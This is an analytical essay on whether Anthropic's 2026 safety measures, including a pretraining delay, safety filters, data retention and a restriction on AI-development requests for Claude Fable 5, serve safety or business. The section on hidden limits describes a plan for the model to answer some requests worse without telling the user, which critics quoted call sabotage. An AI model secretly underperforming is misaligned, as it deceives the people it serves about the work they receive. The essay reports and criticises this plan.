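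The six-week delay in pretraining may give the public less than six weeks of extra time, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then start from a better design. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

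Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve the next. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic loses by delaying, and it captures only part of what the delay achieves. If better security stops a theft, or better training produces a model that doesn't deceive its users, the six weeks could be worth far more than those two or three days. But a reader who takes "six-week delay" to mean that the danger itself is six weeks further off is probably overestimating by a factor of at least ten.

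Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic now has outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They might be able to settle the question if the company lets them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

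OpenAI has also paused training. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that stops after an accident may only be fixing a problem, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety, provided Anthropic had no such problem to fix.

### Does safety work pay for itself?

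The opposing view is that safety work makes models more useful, so developers can recover its cost from customers. This is plausible for many tasks, because a business can give more access to a model that follows instructions and stays within its permissions, and needs fewer people to check its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially.

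Even the training delay may partly pay for itself. A model's weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so it would want to protect them from theft even if it cared only about profit. Better alignment could also make the next Claude easier to sell. Thompson goes further and calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that Anthropic's safety policies are good for its business. The 30-day data retention fits his description best, since customers bore the burden and Anthropic gained records it could find useful later. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but Thompson saw no safeguard that would hold it to that.

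Safety practices can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, he says. If so, a company can get back part of the $40 that its customers won't pay for, because some employees care about strangers and prefer to work there. Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but the recruits he describes are a more promising source of pressure than customers who never notice the difference.

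The view that safety pays doesn't hold in every case. Amodei himself says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which it would not have had to do if every safe choice were also the most profitable. A safety measure that does pay for itself is a strategy credit, and competitors with no interest in safety have the same reason to adopt it. A safety brand adds something only where a company does more than those measures.

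Slowing down is the clearest such case. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a slower race. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field, which they would hardly need if slowing down paid for itself.

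## Can an AI lab restrict its rivals in the name of safety, as Apple did for privacy?

An AI company that falls behind because it is careful could try to slow its rivals too. Apple did something similar for privacy with App Tracking Transparency, which made other companies ask iPhone users for permission to track them. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to keep people from using its new model, Claude Fable 5, to build competing models. It changed its plan after a day of protests, which suggests that it has much less power over its rivals than Apple has.

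### What gives Apple power over other companies

When ATT began, Meta could offer its apps to iPhone owners only through Apple's App Store. Apple's operating system enforced some of ATT's rules automatically, and Apple could remove apps that broke the others. Meta couldn't switch to another supplier, because no other company could sell it access to people who already owned iPhones. Apple's customers had little reason to object, since the cost fell on companies such as Meta.

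A frontier lab controls who can use its models and on what terms. Anthropic forbids customers to develop competing models with Claude, but OpenAI and Google don't need Anthropic's permission to reach their own customers. A rival that wants help with programming can use its own model, buy access to someone else's, or download an open-weight model, whose published weights let anyone run it on their own computers. A lab therefore has about as much power over its rivals as Apple would have had over Meta if it could only forbid Meta's programmers to write software on Macs, since Meta would have bought other computers.

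The further ahead a lab's model is, the more a rival loses by being refused. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 compares it with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model at the time, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Programming test, June 2026 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| FrontierCode (Diamond) | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |

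A programmer who switched from Fable to GPT-5.5 would have lost almost nothing as measured by Terminal-Bench, but a lot as measured by FrontierCode. These tests don't measure skill at building a language model, so they are only a rough guide. A competitor's next release can also erase such a lead. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson takes seriously the possibility that free open models, mostly from China, will keep imitating the best models until customers consider them good enough.

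Anthropic has more power over companies that build products on Claude. Cursor, for example, sells a programming tool that can use Claude but competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. On Cursor's own test, Anthropic's Fable scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 64.3%. If Anthropic kept its best model for Claude Code, Cursor would have to sell a worse product. Thompson predicts that Anthropic will offer more tools of its own while restricting the API that other companies' software uses to access Claude, and that it will give safety as the reason.

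Anthropic didn't restrict its rivals when it launched Fable. It gave API customers full access on the first day, but planned to remove Fable from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when computing capacity allowed. Cursor could therefore rely on Fable more than many of Anthropic's own subscribers.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. They also look for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a filter finds such a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

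Anthropic planned to have Fable answer requests about developing frontier language models less well than it could, with limits that would "not be visible to the user". It could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights. The limits would apply to work such as building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

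Anthropic described the plan on page 13 of a public 319-page system card but left it out of the launch announcement, which covered the other filters at length.

The hidden limits made part of Anthropic's product harder to judge. Few customers would have run into them, but no customer could have been sure of being unaffected. A programmer can usually judge a model's code by running it, but if the code failed, she would have had to wonder whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose.

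Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics thought the limits would prevent academics from testing the model properly. Nathan Lambert, an open-model developer, wrote that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Thompson added that Anthropic had shown it could and would silently alter its models to suit its own policies. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the hidden limits gave its critics a better argument than they had in February.

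Anthropic gave way the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Opus 4.8 would now answer these requests too, with a notice to the user. Developers who use the API would get a reason for each refusal, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought it would have been much better to abandon the restriction, but Anthropic has extended it to newer models. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, an older model, Opus 5, took over the tasks that involved developing frontier language models. Anthropic charges for some of the requests it refuses on these grounds, to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters.

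Apple kept its original ATT prompt for more than five years despite complaints from Meta, publishers and regulators. That probably had as much to do with who was complaining as with Apple's market power. The prompt inconvenienced other companies on behalf of Apple's customers, whereas Anthropic can restrict a rival only by giving some of its own customers a worse product. Those customers can complain, leave, or persuade others to distrust Anthropic.

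### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Fable 5's 30-day data retention affected businesses that had agreements with Anthropic that it would store none of their data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic or the cloud company that supplied the model would now store it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says these customers couldn't opt out. They could keep their old terms only by using older models. Nothing changed for people with personal subscriptions, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

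Anthropic said that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A spy or extortionist may divide an attack into innocent-looking tasks, and a thief may use a login stolen from a legitimate company. To notice these patterns, Anthropic has to compare requests over time, which it can't do if it deletes each one immediately.

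Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. By default, its staff can't read the data. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read it, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic records each access. These are useful protections, but a business customer that had been promised no storage now had to trust Anthropic's internal controls.

Safety and privacy conflict here. Deleting each request, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute does, protects the user but destroys the evidence that Anthropic says it needs. A company that wants to detect slow, scattered attacks on its model can't fully match Apple's promise to delete each request.

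In September Anthropic offered a compromise, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate. More than 100 customers helped design the system, and Anthropic consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack, so customers who disliked Anthropic's terms had an alternative.

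The change is not complete. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day storage as the default for Fable 5.2, the version released in November. Eligible businesses can have their data deleted immediately while they wait for the new system, but only for a limited time and for their own internal applications.

### Thompson's comparison with Apple

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson argues that profit would have led Anthropic to the same policies it explains in terms of safety. Each policy also serves one of three business interests. If models become interchangeable, the profits will go to whoever controls the software people work in, so an AI lab has reason to replace other companies' software with its own. It also needs records of real use to improve its models, and it doesn't want to help its competitors.

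Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere, and that its safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". People who believe they alone take the danger seriously can approve a policy that benefits their company and feel they are doing their duty. Their sincerity also makes the company more effective, because its researchers and salespeople want the same things. Thompson contrasts this with OpenAI, which he says fought internally over whether it was a research lab or a consumer business and lost many of its best people to Anthropic.

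He writes that "the closest analogy is probably Apple", which he says has always presented self-serving actions as doing right by its users, "and often they were". So a policy can benefit the company and still do what the company says it does, as ATT did.

Thompson respects this combination of belief and interest but also fears it. He can choose not to use a smartphone, whereas Anthropic's leaders hope to build a superintelligence that could rival the power of states. He worries that people who are sure of their good intentions will excuse almost anything they do.

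When the hidden limits became public, Thompson wrote, in a passage that the blogger Reece quotes, that he saw them as "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision". Thompson thought Anthropic's employees would see them as a regrettable but understandable safety decision.

### Do the facts fit safety or business better?

Thompson's argument is hard to refute because almost any policy that helps Anthropic could count as evidence for it. Outsiders can't measure how sincerely Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, but they can ask whether a policy is designed to serve its stated purpose even where that hurts the company's business.

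Anthropic said it restricted work on frontier language models because it feared "accelerating other AI developers" whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. The concern came from a passage in its February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe. Faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation, but it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Because the benefit of the restriction was so uncertain, it was a weak reason for secretly giving paying customers worse answers.

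According to the report, Anthropic may also speed up its rivals in other ways. Its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its demand for computing power encourages suppliers to produce more. The Fable restriction doesn't affect either of these.

Anthropic also exempted itself. It reported "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable, before the release. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that the leading lab was using its best model to advance the frontier while denying it to others. He proposed that the leading lab should be the only one not to use its model for this work, because then, "by definition," the frontier wouldn't advance.

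Howard's conclusion doesn't follow, because if the second-best lab used Fable to build something better than Fable, the frontier would have advanced. But he was right that Anthropic had required nothing of itself. Anthropic later adopted an experimental 14-day wait, which is a small step toward his position.

The exemption would make sense if Anthropic were more careful than everyone it restricted. Anthropic evidently believes that it is, but it didn't ask how careful the others were. It planned programmes to let security specialists and biologists it had vetted use the model with fewer filters, but announced nothing similar for AI developers with good safeguards. The restriction therefore looks more like a rule against competitors than one against careless developers, which would need some way to recognise careful ones. In the system card, Anthropic even calls the restriction "competitive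 use safeguards", though it may only have meant that its terms already banned such use.

The restriction therefore looks more like a business decision than a safety decision, at least in its design. Either way, the stakes were probably modest. Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, so rivals would have gained only limited help from the model.

The hacking and biology filters are harder to explain by commercial self-interest. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises the restriction on language-model work but accepts that Anthropic was consistent in imposing these filters. They made Fable noticeably worse for honest customers. At first, even the question "What is protein?" made Fable hand over to Opus 4.8. In the Terminal-Bench test, Fable triggered a filter in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5.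 A company that cared only about sales would have wanted looser filters, since a frustrated biologist could go to a competitor. The filters did help Anthropic commercially in one way, by letting it sell a model it had considered too dangerous to release in April.

The data policy is the clearest test so far of Thompson's theory. He predicted in June that if few customers left over the 30-day rule, it was "only a matter of time" before Anthropic used the data. By September Anthropic was building a system that left the data with the customer. It also promised never to train on business data without explicit permission. A company that wanted the records mainly for training would probably not have done this voluntarily.

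But Anthropic may not have acted entirely voluntarily. It says many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it to store their data, and those customers include large banks whose business it wants. Anthropic is also letting eligible customers go without storage for now, which suggests that the 30-day rule was less essential than it first seemed, though a bank using Claude for its own work is arguably a safer customer than an unknown one. On balance, the change is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted the data, and it suggests that large customers can restrain an AI lab in a way app developers could not restrain Apple.

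### Could regulation give a lab the power it lacks?

A law could bind rivals that Anthropic's terms of service don't cover. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the US government require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and give access to independent evaluators. It also described ways an agency could block models that remained too dangerous. Anthropic already publishes most of the required documents, so it would have less to change than a rival that doesn't. Developers of open-weight models could have the most trouble complying, because they can't enforce safeguards on copies that other people run. Their models are among the substitutes that limit Anthropic's power. The rules would exempt smaller newcomers, though, because they cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from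 AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic would have to obey the same rules, and it suggests forbidding the agency from favouring any developer for reasons unrelated to risk. Apple wrote ATT and interprets it, whereas Anthropic would have to persuade legislators and then accept an agency's decisions.

The government had already shown that it could use such power against Anthropic. Soon after Fable's release, it learned of a way around the model's filters and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by shutting down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It objected that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could find without bypassing any filters. Those models stayed on sale, and Anthropic brought Fable back after training a new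 filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases.
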